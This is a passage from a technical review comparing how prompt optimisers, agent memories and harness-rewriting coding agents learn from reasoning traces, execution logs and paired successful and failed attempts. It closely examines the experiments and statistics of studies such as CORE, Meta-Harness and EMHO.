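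The selected prompts add only about 56 tokens to the original on average, and none contains reasoning about a particular problem. Of the 80 prompts, 56% include advice to keep track of the program's state or its changes, 48% to work through concrete examples and 31% to check edge cases. An experienced programmer could have written much of this advice without reading any traces. The student's answers were also longer with the advice than without it in 86 of 96 test sets, so some of the improvement may come from the extra working. A comparison with a generic instruction to work step by step, which the paper's first version suggested as future work, would help to measure this effect.

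### Withholding the traces

In the trace-removal test, the teacher writes advice based on the flipped cases without their reasoning traces. It still receives the problem, the correct answer, the two visible responses and their scores, which identify the successful attempt. Faisal and colleagues then compare this advice with advice from the full method.

Advice based on full traces scored higher than advice written without them in 13 of the 16 combinations of student and task, with an average advantage of 2.9 points. The full method gained 3.5 points over the original prompt, so advice written without traces apparently gained only about 0.6. This agrees with the ContraPrompt ablation, in which pairs of final answers added nothing. However, the relative loss from removing traces is smaller here, at roughly 4% of the students' average score of about 67%, compared with 16% for ContraPrompt.

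Only five of the 16 differences had a p-value below 0.05, but we would expect about one if the traces made no difference. The evidence about any particular student and task is still weak. The tests could also easily miss a real effect of this size. If the two kinds of advice lead to different verdicts on a fifth of the 800 input-prediction problems, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, and a true advantage of 2.9 points would fail to reach significance about half the time.

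The direction of the results is more informative. If each combination were equally likely to favour either kind of advice, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would happen about 2% of the time. This calculation treats the 16 results as independent, but they aren't, because the students answered the same problems and the same teacher models wrote all the advice. The evidence for an average benefit is therefore reasonable but weaker than the 2% suggests.

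The significance tests also don't account for variation in the prompts the teacher writes. They compare one set of prompts with another on these problems, but the teacher runs at temperature 0.7 and would write different prompts if it were run again. Repeating the whole process several times, with and without traces, would show how often the trace-based prompts perform better.

### What the comparison leaves in

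Only one attempt in each pair has a separate trace. It is the successful attempt in an improvement and the failed attempt in a regression. Unlike ContraPrompt's extractor, the teacher never compares a failed trace with a successful one. The 2.9 points therefore measure the value of seeing the model's reasoning in only one of the attempts.

The version without traces also leaves some reasoning visible. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics and science questions to Qwen3 models, which let users turn thinking on or off. With thinking off, another model judged that 92% to 100% of the responses contained reasoning in the visible text, depending on the model and the test. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 958 tokens with thinking off and 4,384 with it on.

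Wang and colleagues also tested two of the students in the programming study, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. These models may behave differently on programming tasks, but some of the responses that the teacher compared probably included working, so removing the trace measures what it adds to the visible responses. A strict answer-only version would cut each response down to the predicted output or the finished program. The teacher would then have less information, so the gap between traces and bare answers could well be larger than 2.9 points. But the 2.9 points may overstate the value of traces if the teacher kept instructions written for them, or if its shorter input led to less detailed advice.

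Each student answered each problem only once in each mode, so some flips are luck, but the teacher will still explain them as effects of thinking. Faisal and colleagues did not have the explanations independently checked, and they caution that the test doesn't prove that any particular explanation is causally correct. A teacher could misdiagnose many cases and still produce good general advice, since it has the correct answers and extensive programming knowledge.

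The teacher may not need the whole trace. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) cut stored traces short and had Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, write a solution from what remained. Keeping only the first half caused no statistically significant drop in correctness. This suggests that much of a trace is redundant, although the teacher's task is to write advice for other problems rather than finish a solution. Repeating the trace-removal test with half traces would show whether the result also holds for the teacher.

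### Advice from another model's mistakes

Faisal and colleagues also gave each student advice based on another student's flipped cases. If the traces mainly show a model's own bad habits, this advice should help a different model very little.

| Task | Average gain from own advice | Average gain from another student's advice | Transfers that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception prediction | 6.0 | 4.4 | 48 of 60 |
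| Code generation | 3.7 | 2.7 | 34 of 48 |
| Input prediction | 3.6 | −0.7 | 32 of 60 |
| Output prediction | 0.8 | −0.7 | 34 of 60 |

The two columns of gains are only roughly comparable, because the transfer tests used just the older code-generation problems and a sample of the output-prediction ones. Still, advice on exceptions and code generation kept about three quarters of its benefit when given to another model, while advice on input prediction lost all of it. Faisal and colleagues suggest that instructions transfer well when they call for a check with a definite answer, such as whether an operation works on a given type of data, and that strategies suited to one model are harder to reuse.

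The advice that transfers best consists largely of facts and checks that apply to any programmer, and a strong teacher might be able to suggest these from the problems and correct answers alone. Testing whether advice written without traces transfers equally well would help separate general knowledge about the task from knowledge about the student.

Transfer also depends on its direction. Advice from Gemma-4-E4B raised Gemma-4-E2B's score by 4.2 points on average, but advice in the opposite direction lowered Gemma-4-E4B's by 2.4. The two models often fail on the same problems, but this overlap can't explain the difference. In the first version of the paper, which included a fifth task about invented library functions, transferred advice fixed 21.3% of the failures that both models shared, compared with 49.1% of those that only the receiving model made. This is probably because shared failures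 include the hardest problems, which the model supplying the advice had also failed to solve with thinking off.

### A near tie with GEPA

Faisal and colleagues' method and GEPA performed about equally well, with each ahead in some settings. Since GEPA doesn't pair attempts, this result gives little support to the idea that pairing is better than other ways of reading traces. The comparison used only one configuration of GEPA and one evaluation budget, so a different setup could change which method does better.

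The prompts differ more than the scores. One test problem is to count the strings a person might have meant to type, given that they held a key down too long at most once. For "aaaa" there are four possibilities, from one "a" to four. GEPA's prompt for Qwen3-4B was 918 tokens long and included detailed solutions to three unrelated problems. It also recommended dynamic programming, which builds an answer from a table of partial results, for problems that allow a limited number of special actions. The student followed this advice but didn't record whether the one mistake had already happened, and it answered 5 instead of 4.

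The paired method's 81-token prompt told the student to derive the exact counting rule, check it against the problem statement and try a difficult example. The student found the right rule: a run of L identical letters allows L − 1 shorter versions, and the unchanged string adds one more possibility. Faisal and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for GEPA's failures on varied programming problems, but it is a single example with one response per prompt. Removing the worked solutions from GEPA's prompt would test the explanation directly.

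The teacher's work also cost more in total with GEPA when both methods ran the students a similar amount. The paired method's cost depends on the number of flipped cases, because the teacher analyses each one separately. Faisal and colleagues estimate that a limit of 64 cases per fold would keep the paired method cheaper than GEPA on every task.

### Agents that learn from runs without thinking

Experiments on agents are less favourable to traces. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code logs of GPT-5.4-mini attempting tasks and had it write a page or two of advice. One version drew on runs of the same tasks with thinking both on and off, and the other only on runs with thinking off. GPT-5.4-mini then attempted new tasks with thinking off, using each version in turn.

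| Success rate on new tasks | Advice from runs with thinking on and off | Advice from runs with thinking off only |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text-based world | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Spreadsheet editing | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Telecom customer service | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| Retail customer service | 45.8% | 40.8% |

The averages are 51.4% with the thinking runs and 52.2% without them. Leaving out the thinking runs removes their actions and successes as well as their traces. Together, these brought no overall benefit. It is less clear how much reasoning the coding agent read, because the paper describes the combined logs as including reasoning traces, but its list of what each log records mentions only observations, actions, tool calls, visible outputs and rewards.

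Singh and colleagues produced each version of the advice only once and warn that the differences could be noise. Their later paper, *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026), supports this warning. For that paper, they wrote three separate sets of advice for each kind of task, again from runs with thinking off. The average success rate was 83.3% on the household tasks and 39.2% on telecom, up from 78.7% and 33.3% for the single versions. Writing the advice again changed these scores more than adding the thinking runs had. On the household tasks, it also moved the advice written without the thinking runs ahead of the advice written with them.

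The spreadsheet result is the largest difference in the table. Singh and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may have made the coding agent focus more on the model's assumptions about a spreadsheet than on the file's contents, but they did not test this explanation.

An agent's log can also show a mistake even when it contains no reasoning trace. In the retail tasks, GPT-5.4-mini often looked up customers with made-up details before the customers had given their real ones. This happened in 59% of the training runs with thinking off and caused 94% of the tool errors, so the coding agent could find the problem by counting failed calls. When a student predicts a program's output, no tool call shows the faulty step, and a wrong answer may come with only a few lines of working. That may be why traces made more difference in the programming study.

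## Comparing a failure with a success, or reading only one of them

In the programming study, the teacher read the reasoning behind only one of the two attempts, so the results can't show whether a second trace would have helped. *CORE* (Nasvytis, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the trace of a failed attempt with that of a successful one, and by running versions that read only the failed trace or only the successful one. Reading both worked best, but the failed trace alone produced most of the gain.

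### How CORE turns a failure into a lesson

The Stanford group designed CORE (Contrastive Reflection) for tasks where a program can check the answer. CORE keeps the model's weights fixed and builds up a store of short written lessons, which the group calls insights.

Before training, the model attempts each training problem ten times without any insights. The share it gets right is the problem's baseline, b. The program then repeatedly picks a problem, favouring those the model often gets wrong. Each time, it adds at most 25 stored insights to the prompt and has the model try again. The reward, r, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

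After a wrong answer, the program searches its record of past successes for the most similar problem, which can be the same problem if the model has solved it before. If that problem has several successful attempts, the program picks the one whose reasoning most resembles the failed attempt, so the two traces have fewer incidental differences. The model reads both traces and writes a few candidate insights about how they differ.

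CORE then tests each candidate by having the model retry the failed problem with that candidate as the only insight in its prompt. It keeps the candidate if the share of correct retries is greater than b + δ, where δ is a safety margin. The experiments used one retry and a margin of zero, so CORE kept a candidate if the model solved the problem on that retry.

CORE also keeps a running average of each insight's utility. Every time an insight is in the prompt, its utility for that attempt is

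U = r − b.

Suppose the model solves a puzzle in 3 of its 10 baseline attempts, so the baseline success rate b is 0.3. A success with the insight scores 0.7 and a failure scores −0.3. If the insight makes no difference, the success rate stays at 30% and the average utility is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. If the insight raises the success rate to 50%, the average is 0.2. Subtracting the baseline prevents an insight from looking useful just because the problems were easy. For a new problem, CORE chooses the insights with the highest utility on similar training problems.

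The example also shows that the admission test is lenient. A useless insight has a 30% chance of passing, so if the model writes three, the chance that at least one passes is about 66%. An insight that passes this way starts with a utility of 0.7 from its lucky trial. Later attempts can correct this figure, but only slowly, because every insight in the prompt receives the same score whether or not the model used it.

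### Results on four kinds of puzzle

Nasvytis and colleagues tested CORE with gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on four tasks. Tower of Hanoi involves moving discs between pegs, MathGAP consists of arithmetic word problems, and ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles. In matchstick arithmetic, the model must move one stick to make a false equation in Roman numerals true. They trained on 5, 10 or 100 problems, tested on 100 others, and ran each condition three times.

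The competing methods included GEPA and MemRL, which stores summaries of past attempts with estimates of their value. Each cell below gives CORE's accuracy, then that of the best competing method in that condition.

| Task | Before learning | 5 training problems | 10 training problems | 100 training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matchstick arithmetic | 68.1% | 87.3 / 70.3 | 90.7 / 69.3 | 87.0 / 77.0 |
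| MathGAP | 47.2% | 87.3 / 85.3 | 83.0 / 79.0 | 84.3 / 83.3 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 17.9% | 40.0 / 51.7 | 42.3 / 39.3 | 42.7 / 72.7 |
| ZebraLogic | 50.9% | 70.0 / 68.3 | 71.7 / 57.0 | 66.3 / 70.7 |

CORE came first in nine of the 12 conditions. It lost to MemRL on Tower of Hanoi with 5 and 100 training problems, and to GEPA on ZebraLogic with 100. Several of its wins were by only a point or two, and it led by a wide margin at every training size only on matchstick arithmetic.

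CORE did about as well with 5 problems as with 100. Its average over the four tasks was 71.2% with 5 problems, 71.9% with 10 and 70.1% with 100. MemRL's average rose from 57.4% with 10 problems to 71.3% with 100, slightly above CORE's average with the same number. That lead comes entirely from Tower of Hanoi, where MemRL's three runs varied widely.

Another method compared with CORE, Episodic RAG, put the raw traces of a past success and a past failure into the prompt, each from a problem similar to the new one. With ten training problems it averaged 48.8%, less than three points above the untrained model, although it added about 36 times as many tokens to each prompt as CORE did. The two raw traces therefore helped this model little when it had to read them while solving a problem. This fits the idea that a model with limited ability can get more usable information from a summary than from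 the trace itself, though Episodic RAG also lacked CORE's admission test and utility scores.

### Removing one trace from the pair

For the ablations, Nasvytis and colleagues used ten training problems and averaged the final improvement in accuracy over the four tasks.

| Version of CORE | Mean improvement |
|---|---|
| Reads a failed and a successful trace | 0.268 |
| Reads only the failed trace | 0.234 |
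| Reads only a successful trace | 0.203 |
| Reads both, but ignores utility when choosing insights | 0.227 |

Using only the failed trace gave 87% of the full improvement, and using only the successful trace gave 76%. Comparing the two traces added 3.4 percentage points over the failed trace alone, a modest gain for three runs, and 6.5 points over the successful trace alone. CORE's average over the four tasks has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the other versions vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The 3.4-point gain is then 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive, and the 6.5-point gain is more than three.

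Most of the pairs in this experiment were probably two attempts at the same problem. With 2,000 training attempts on ten problems, the model tried each one about 200 times on average, and the search for a similar success returns the same problem whenever the model has solved it before. The ablation therefore provides little evidence about pairing attempts at different problems. It avoids the main weakness of ContraPrompt's pairs, because no error message comes between the two attempts, although their prompts may contain different insights.

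Ignoring utility lowered performance by 4.1 points, slightly more than leaving out the successful trace did. Utility depends only on whether answers were right, so in this system answer-level feedback about which lessons work helped at least as much as a second trace.

No version of CORE withheld the traces, and none removed the admission test. A model could write plausible advice from the problem and its correct answer alone, and the test and the utility scores could then select the advice that happened to help. CORE had many insights to select from: after 2,000 attempts, it had stored from 65 on MathGAP to 143 on matchstick arithmetic. An answer-only version of CORE would show how much of the gain depends on the traces.

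That version would be most informative on matchstick arithmetic. One of CORE's high-utility insights there is that turning a minus sign into a second equals sign can make a three-part equation. In VI − V = V, moving the I from VI onto the minus sign gives V = V = V. This trick is visible in the solved equation, without the model's reasoning. Other insights concern how to work through a problem, such as updating everyone's totals as soon as one person in a word problem gives something to another. These are less likely to come from the answers alone.

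### Successes on other questions

A model that has never solved a problem may have solved similar ones, and its failures can be compared with those successes. Koh and colleagues, whose method is also called Contrastive Reflection, pair errors with successes on different HotpotQA questions. A decision tree sorts 2,000 training questions into groups by features of the model's output, such as answer length. The teacher model then reads errors and successes from a group with many errors and writes one change to the prompt.

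Koh and colleagues compared this with two other ways of choosing the examples. The table shows how many of the 500 test questions each change turned from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

| What the teacher read | Gain in points | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and successes from the same group | 9.0 | 54 | 9 |
| Errors and successes chosen at random | 7.6 | 52 | 14 |
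| Errors from one group, without successes | 3.2 | 35 | 19 |

Including successes nearly tripled the gain. A teacher shown only errors can write an instruction that fixes them but spoils answers that were already good, and the last column fits this explanation. Choosing successes from the same group added only 1.4 points, or seven questions, which could easily be chance. Koh and colleagues used only one random seed.

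This is good evidence that showing the teacher successes helps, but weak evidence that showing it traces does. The winning change was the rule about giving only the shortest exact answer, which a teacher could have found without traces.

The program also used scores to reject the teacher's second change, which was meant to stop the model from leaving out necessary details. The change corrected 7 validation answers but made 36 correct ones wrong. Comparing failures with successes can evidently produce harmful advice, so both this method and CORE test each lesson before keeping it.

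### Agents that remember successes, failures or both

Agent developers face a similar choice when they build a memory of lessons from past tasks. Their experiments usually draw successes and failures from different tasks, so they don't hold the task constant as paired attempts do. Three of these experiments compare memories with and without lessons from failures.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 187 online shopping tasks. Its agent judges whether each run succeeded, then writes general strategies from the successes and warnings from the failures. The paper also added failures to two earlier systems that normally store only successes. Synapse keeps whole runs, and AWM turns them into step-by-step workflows.

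*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tests a GPT-5.5 agent on 720 tasks in which it must find and use the right software tools. A model looks for effective and ineffective behaviour within each run, so a single run can supply lessons about both.

In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) mixed ordinary questions with questions that have no valid answer, such as those based on a false premise. Accuracy on the ordinary questions makes up 70% of their score, and suitable responses to the others make up 30%. They recorded the same experience in several forms, including short summaries of a run and one-sentence principles.

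| Study and form of memory | No memory | Successes only | Failures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, strategies and warnings | 39.0 | 46.5 | not tested | 49.7 |
| The same tasks, whole runs (Synapse) | 39.0 | 40.6 | not tested | 41.7 |
| The same tasks, workflows (AWM) | 39.0 | 44.4 | not tested | 42.2 |
| *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, procedural advice | 68.1 | 72.2 | 71.0 | 73.2 |
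| Tan and colleagues, run summaries, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6 | 47.8 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| The same questions and model, principles | 41.6 | 43.5 | 46.9 | 45.9 |
| The same questions, run summaries, Qwen3-235B | 42.0 | 48.4 | 39.5 | 40.9 |

Memory built from successes alone beat having no memory in every row, but the value of failures depends on how the system writes them down. On the shopping tasks, failures helped when the agent turned them into warnings and hurt when AWM turned them into workflows. This makes sense because a workflow is a procedure to follow, and a failed run may provide a poor procedure. The differences are small, though, with six more tasks solved in the first case and four fewer in the second.

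The pattern was clearer in Tan and colleagues' results, where summaries of successes beat summaries of failures by 4.0 points with DeepSeek and 8.8 with Qwen. Principles drawn from failures beat those drawn from successes by 3.4 points with DeepSeek and 1.8 with Qwen, although with Qwen neither kind beat having no memory. A principle drawn from a failure can give the agent a rule for avoiding the mistake, while a summary of the failure mainly shows it what went wrong.

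The tool-use study found no significant difference in final accuracy whether the agent's memory held lessons from failures, successes or both, but the agent behaved differently. It found 81.0% of the tools it needed with lessons from failures and 78.7% with lessons from successes. With lessons from successes, it finished in 5.4 turns instead of 6.3 and made fewer faulty calls. Lessons from failures often contained advice to keep looking for missing pieces, while those from successes contained advice on organising the work. The study doesn't separate the source of a lesson from the kind of advice it contains, and the agent with both memories could also hold twice as many lessons.

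*MAGE* (2026) describes a system that stores a model's own correct reasoning traces alongside corrections that a teacher model writes after failures. Removing the correct traces but keeping the corrections lowered performance on all five reasoning benchmarks. Again, the traces and corrections differ in more than whether the attempt succeeded, because the traces are the model's own work and the corrections are a teacher's advice.

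Ouyang and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to CORE's, in which the agent attempted each shopping task five times. Counting the best attempt at each task, the agent succeeded on 55.1% of tasks when lessons came from comparing the five attempts and 52.4% when they came from each attempt separately. This gain of five tasks is in the same direction as the result of CORE's ablation and similarly modest.

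### Why a single failed run can mislead

A single failure often has several possible explanations, and a model that picks the wrong one stores a bad lesson. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025) saw the effect of this in *Remember Me, Refine Me* when they tested ways of adding to an agent's memory as it worked. The initial memory came from eight attempts at each training task, so the model could compare successes with failures. On a test of multi-step tool use, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.3% of the time without memory and 44.5% with the initial memory.

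Adding lessons from every new run lowered the success rate to 40.8%, which removed nearly all the benefit. Adding lessons only from successful runs gave 44.3%. Cao and colleagues suggest that one failed run contains too little context for a reliable diagnosis. After a failure, they therefore have the agent retry with the proposed lesson, and they keep the lesson only if the retry succeeds. This check, which is much like CORE's admission test, raised the success rate slightly, to 45.0%.

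Pruning can help even when the lessons come from comparisons. *CONTRAMEM* (2026) presents a memory built by contrasting the runs of different models. When its program merged and removed overlapping lessons instead of keeping every one, the memory shrank by a quarter and GPT-5.5's success rate on new tasks rose from 65.0% to 71.9%. Both conditions started with the same candidate lessons.

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent always solved without memory. According to a judging model, 52% of these failures happened because the agent followed something in its memory, most often a lesson that was wrong. In one case, the agent's memory included the lesson that a household task was finished once an object stood beside a lit lamp, although the run that the lesson came from contradicted this.

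Their remedy is to let the agent check a lesson against the run it came from. Across eight sets of tasks, agents with access to the original runs averaged 90.2%, compared with 87.0% for agents with only the same lessons. They also failed less often on tasks they could solve without memory (4.5% versus 6.5%). This is direct evidence that the runs contain useful information missing from the lessons. But the runs include actions and observations as well as reasoning, and the prompt told the agent when to consult them, so the gain isn't due to reasoning traces alone.

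An agent's actions can be informative even without its written reasoning. In *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) discard the agent's reasoning and score each run on whether it succeeded and how well it went, deducting marks for unnecessary length, invalid actions, loops and early errors. Their system uses these scores to choose which good and bad runs to compare and to estimate which lessons help.

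On household tasks in a text-based world, replacing this score with success or failure alone lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 91.4% to 78.8% in familiar settings. The rate recovered to 84.8% when the system ignored its estimates of which lessons were useful and chose lessons by similarity, so about half of the loss came from misleading estimates. CORE's utility scores also rely on success or failure alone, yet they improved its results, so scoring lessons by outcome works better in some cases than in others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the estimates were poor because DeepSeek succeeded so often that the outcomes gave little evidence of which lessons had helped.

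## Scores, summaries or full logs as feedback for redesigning an AI system

The methods described so far mostly improve a model by giving it better advice. Advice can't repair a fault in the harness, the code around the model that controls what it sees, what it stores and which tools it can use. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent rewrite harnesses and varied the feedback it got on earlier versions. With full execution logs, the agent wrote much better harnesses than with scores alone. Adding summaries to the scores made no clear difference.

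### How the search works

A Meta-Harness search begins with a few existing harnesses for a task. A program runs each one on a fixed group of problems, called the search set, and saves its source code, scores and logs in a folder. The logs record the prompts, the model's outputs, any tool calls and changes to stored state. Each round then has four steps:

1. The proposer, which is the coding agent Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, searches the folders with ordinary command-line tools and opens the files it wants.
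2. It works out what went wrong in earlier versions and writes one or more new harnesses, each a single Python file.
3. A quick test rejects any harness that doesn't run.
4. The program runs the others on the search set and adds their code, scores and logs to the folders.

A typical search tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds, and the model inside the harness never changes. One test of a harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, whereas Lee, Nair and colleagues estimate that GEPA works with about 8,000 tokens at each step. The logs are far too long to put in a prompt, so the Meta-Harness proposer has to choose what to read. It opened a median of 82 files per round in a search on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Source code made up 41% of those files and logs 40%.

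### A diagnosis in the third round

The TerminalBench-2 search started from Terminus-KIRA, a strong harness that scored 64.4%. In the first round, the proposer found and removed stray terminal markers in the text shown to the model. In the second, it also removed a step that made the agent confirm twice that it had finished. Both versions used a rewritten prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself. They scored 58.9% and 57.8%, worse than the original.

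In the third round, the proposer concluded that the new prompt's clean-up instruction had led the agent to delete things it still needed. It went back to the old prompt but kept the fix for the markers, and this version scored 63.3%.

Lee, Nair and colleagues present this as an example of causal reasoning that full logs make possible. But part of that reasoning requires only code and scores. Two versions with different repairs had both done worse, and an obvious change they shared was the prompt. The logs could also show the mechanism, with an agent deleting a file and then failing because the file was missing.

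That mechanism matters because the scores are weak evidence. All four percentages are consistent with whole numbers of successes in 90 attempts (58, 53, 52 and 57). If the attempts are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the first two versions may not have been worse.

A convincing diagnosis doesn't guarantee a better harness either. In the fourth round, the proposer found that when an agent declared a task finished and then ran another command to check its work, the harness discarded the declaration. On one task, this had kept agents working for 30 to 60 steps after they had effectively solved it. The repaired harness still scored below the original, as did the next two attempts.

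The seventh version was the best so far. It kept the existing code unchanged and added a description of the computer to the first prompt, including its files and installed programming languages. Agents had been spending their first two to four turns finding this out. On the public leaderboard, where scores are higher than in the search, the final harness reached 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. The search had used the same 89 tasks, which gives the new harness an advantage.

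### The three kinds of feedback compared

Lee, Nair and colleagues used text classification to compare the kinds of feedback. The model, GPT-OSS-120B, receives labelled examples one at a time and then labels new cases, while the harness decides which examples to store and show. Across three datasets, the model predicts criminal charges from the facts of a case, diseases from symptoms, and the chemicals needed to make a given molecule.

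In all three conditions, the proposer could read the source code and scores of earlier harnesses. It had nothing else in the first condition, summaries written by a language model in the second, and the full logs in the third. The main search produced 40 harnesses.

| Feedback, in addition to source code | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Harnesses that beat the model without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
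| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Scores and full logs | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

The median harness written with full logs beat the best harness written with either scores alone or summaries. Summaries had no clear effect compared with scores alone. The median was slightly higher with summaries and the best score was lower, but a score of about 40% on 100 examples has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 2.6-point difference in best scores means little.

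In a separate control, the proposer wrote each harness independently from the starting versions, without learning from its earlier attempts. The median was 34.0% and the best was 44.2%. A growing history of code and scores, with or without summaries, was therefore no more useful than no history.

The 15-point gap between the medians is too large to be explained by a few lucky questions, but the search with full logs could have done well by chance. It needed only four evaluations to match the final accuracy of the best rival optimisers. Later harnesses can build on earlier ones, so one good early idea could raise nearly all later scores, and the 40 harnesses are not 40 independent tests of the logs. Lee, Nair and colleagues appear to have run only one search per condition. Running several would show how reliably the logs lead to such an idea.

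With logs, the proposer also has many more files to examine before it writes anything, so some of the benefit may come from the extra thinking this prompts rather than from what the logs contain. Giving the proposer logs from an unrelated task would help to test this.

All the accuracies in the table come from the search set. On separate test questions, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best of the hand-designed harnesses. Most of that lead came from the criminal charges, where the chosen harness scored 45% and ACE scored 29%. On the chemistry questions it was 2 points behind ACE. The chosen harness lists every possible label, shows a relevant example of each, and places similar examples with different labels side by side.

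### What a summary can leave out

A summarizer has to decide what matters before anyone knows where the fault is. Suppose a harness shows the model five similar past cases with their labels, but a bug cuts off long cases before the label. The summarizer might write that the model confuses theft with fraud. That is true, but it could lead the proposer to add advice about the difference rather than fixing the bug. The full log contains the actual prompts, so a proposer that reads a few of them can see that the labels are missing.

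Summaries are especially likely to leave out harness faults because the cause can come many steps before the failure. A decision about what to store may do no harm until the harness retrieves the wrong item much later. A summary focused on the failed answer will probably omit the storage decision.

In the CORE experiments, short lessons worked better than raw traces, but the model had to read the traces while solving a new problem. The Meta-Harness proposer can search its logs for an error message and open only the relevant lines, so the length of the logs is less of an obstacle. In effect, it makes its own summary after choosing what to search for.

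The experiment tested only one way of writing summaries. A program could instead list every failed case with the examples the harness retrieved for it, or a second model could answer the proposer's questions about the logs. Either approach might keep most of the benefit of full logs while using much less compute.

GEPA also learns from traces, but it did poorly on the same classification task, with a median score of 32.6% and a best score of 40.2%. It reads only a few traces at a time and uses a different search method, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

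### An apparent replication

Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, report almost the same result. Their system, developed at Adobe, also uses Claude Code to rewrite harnesses, but it rewards safety and low token use as well as accuracy. For text classification, the best accuracy was 41.0% with scores only, 34.9% with scores and summaries, and 57.0% with full traces.

There are several reasons not to count this as independent confirmation. The first and last figures are Meta-Harness's best scores, 41.3% and 56.7%, rounded to whole numbers. The middle figure matches Meta-Harness's *median* score for summaries, not its best, which was 38.7%. Mukherjee and Tanjim describe a search set of 50 examples, so one run of a harness can only score a multiple of 2%, and none of the three figures is a multiple of 2%. The scores also don't fit the rest of their paper, in which every version of MoMHa averages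 between 65% and 73% on text classification. Until they give details of the runs that produced the three figures, it is safest to treat the Meta-Harness ablation as unreplicated.

Their paper reports much fuller results for a second ablation, which, unlike the first, found almost no average benefit from traces. One version of the proposer received a single overall reward for each harness instead of traces of individual examples. The resulting harnesses averaged 63.9% over 17 tasks and 12 models, compared with 64.1% for the full system. The full system did better on ten tasks and worse on seven. It was 8.8 points ahead on a test of refusing physically dangerous requests and 10.6 points behind on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark. On text classification, the traces added 2 points instead of 16.

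The difference was probably small partly because the instructions for both versions of the proposer included a library of strategies for each kind of task and a list of common failures from earlier runs. Mukherjee and Tanjim explain that this advice saves the proposer from rediscovering such things in the traces. Logs should matter less when someone has already studied similar logs and written down the lessons.

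### A test with simulated robots

*EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that move through simulated rooms and handle objects. The simulator gives these agents little explanation when they fail. It reports whether an action was valid and, at the end, whether the task succeeded. The same model, Qwen3.8-27B in the ablation, controls the agent and rewrites its harness over ten rounds. The system keeps a new harness only if the agent succeeds more often with it on the search set.

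The ablation used one group of navigation tasks and varied two kinds of feedback: logs of individual episodes, and the history of earlier harnesses with their scores. The percentages are consistent with a search set of 30 episodes.

| Feedback to the optimiser | Success rate | Episodes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting harness) | 60.0% | 18 |
| Current harness and its score only | 63.3% | 19 |
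| Logs, without the history | 66.7% | 20 |
| History, without the logs | 70.0% | 21 |
| Logs and history | 76.7% | 23 |

The full system and the score-only version differ by 13.4 points, but the score-only version lacks the history as well as the logs. In Meta-Harness, the proposer kept the earlier code and scores in every condition. The matching comparison here is between the last two rows, which differ by two episodes. The history alone did better than the logs alone by one episode.

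As with ContraPrompt's choice of a final prompt, some of the improvement may be luck. If ten harnesses each had a 60% chance of success on every episode, the luckiest would succeed in about 22 of 30 on average. Luck would matter less if the agent almost always wins some episodes and almost always loses others. Even so, the table can at most suggest how the rows rank, and another set of runs could easily change that ranking.

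Lee, Kim and colleagues report the ablation only on the search set, where overfitting would not show. They note that in several of their runs, later harnesses held steady or improved on the search set but levelled off or got worse on new tasks. Repeating the ablation on new episodes, with several searches per condition, would be much more informative.

### Execution logs as evidence about reasoning traces

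None of these experiments isolates the effect of the model's written reasoning. When Lee, Nair and colleagues withheld the logs, they removed prompts, tool calls and stored state along with any written reasoning. A large gain from logs therefore doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed, if it contributed at all. ContraPrompt's answer-only ablation withheld only the reasoning, so it is closer to a test of reasoning traces.

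Many of the faults in these studies appear in parts of the log that the model didn't write:

| Part of the log | Fault it can show | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Text shown to the model | Stray terminal markers mixed in with the results | Meta-Harness |
| Stored state | The harness forgets that the agent has declared the task finished | Meta-Harness |
| Tool calls | The agent spends its first turns finding out what the computer has installed | Meta-Harness |
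| Actions and replies from the simulator | The agent keeps trying to move in a blocked direction | EMHO |
| The model's written plan | The agent picks the wrong object before it starts to move | EMHO |

Only the last row depends on text the model wrote. EMHO's logs include a plan at each step, and after the harness changed, the rate of wrong-object choices in the first plan fell from 50% to 34% on one group of tasks. Identifying blocked moves didn't require such text. The rewritten harness recorded them and told the agent to take a detour or turn before trying again. The share of valid actions right after a blocked move rose from about 44% to 68%.

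Logged prompts and tool calls are also more reliable evidence than the model's reasoning. A program records them, so they accurately show what the system did. The reasoning is the model's own account and may be incomplete or wrong, but it can include information that the rest of the log lacks, such as why an agent chose one of two reasonable actions.

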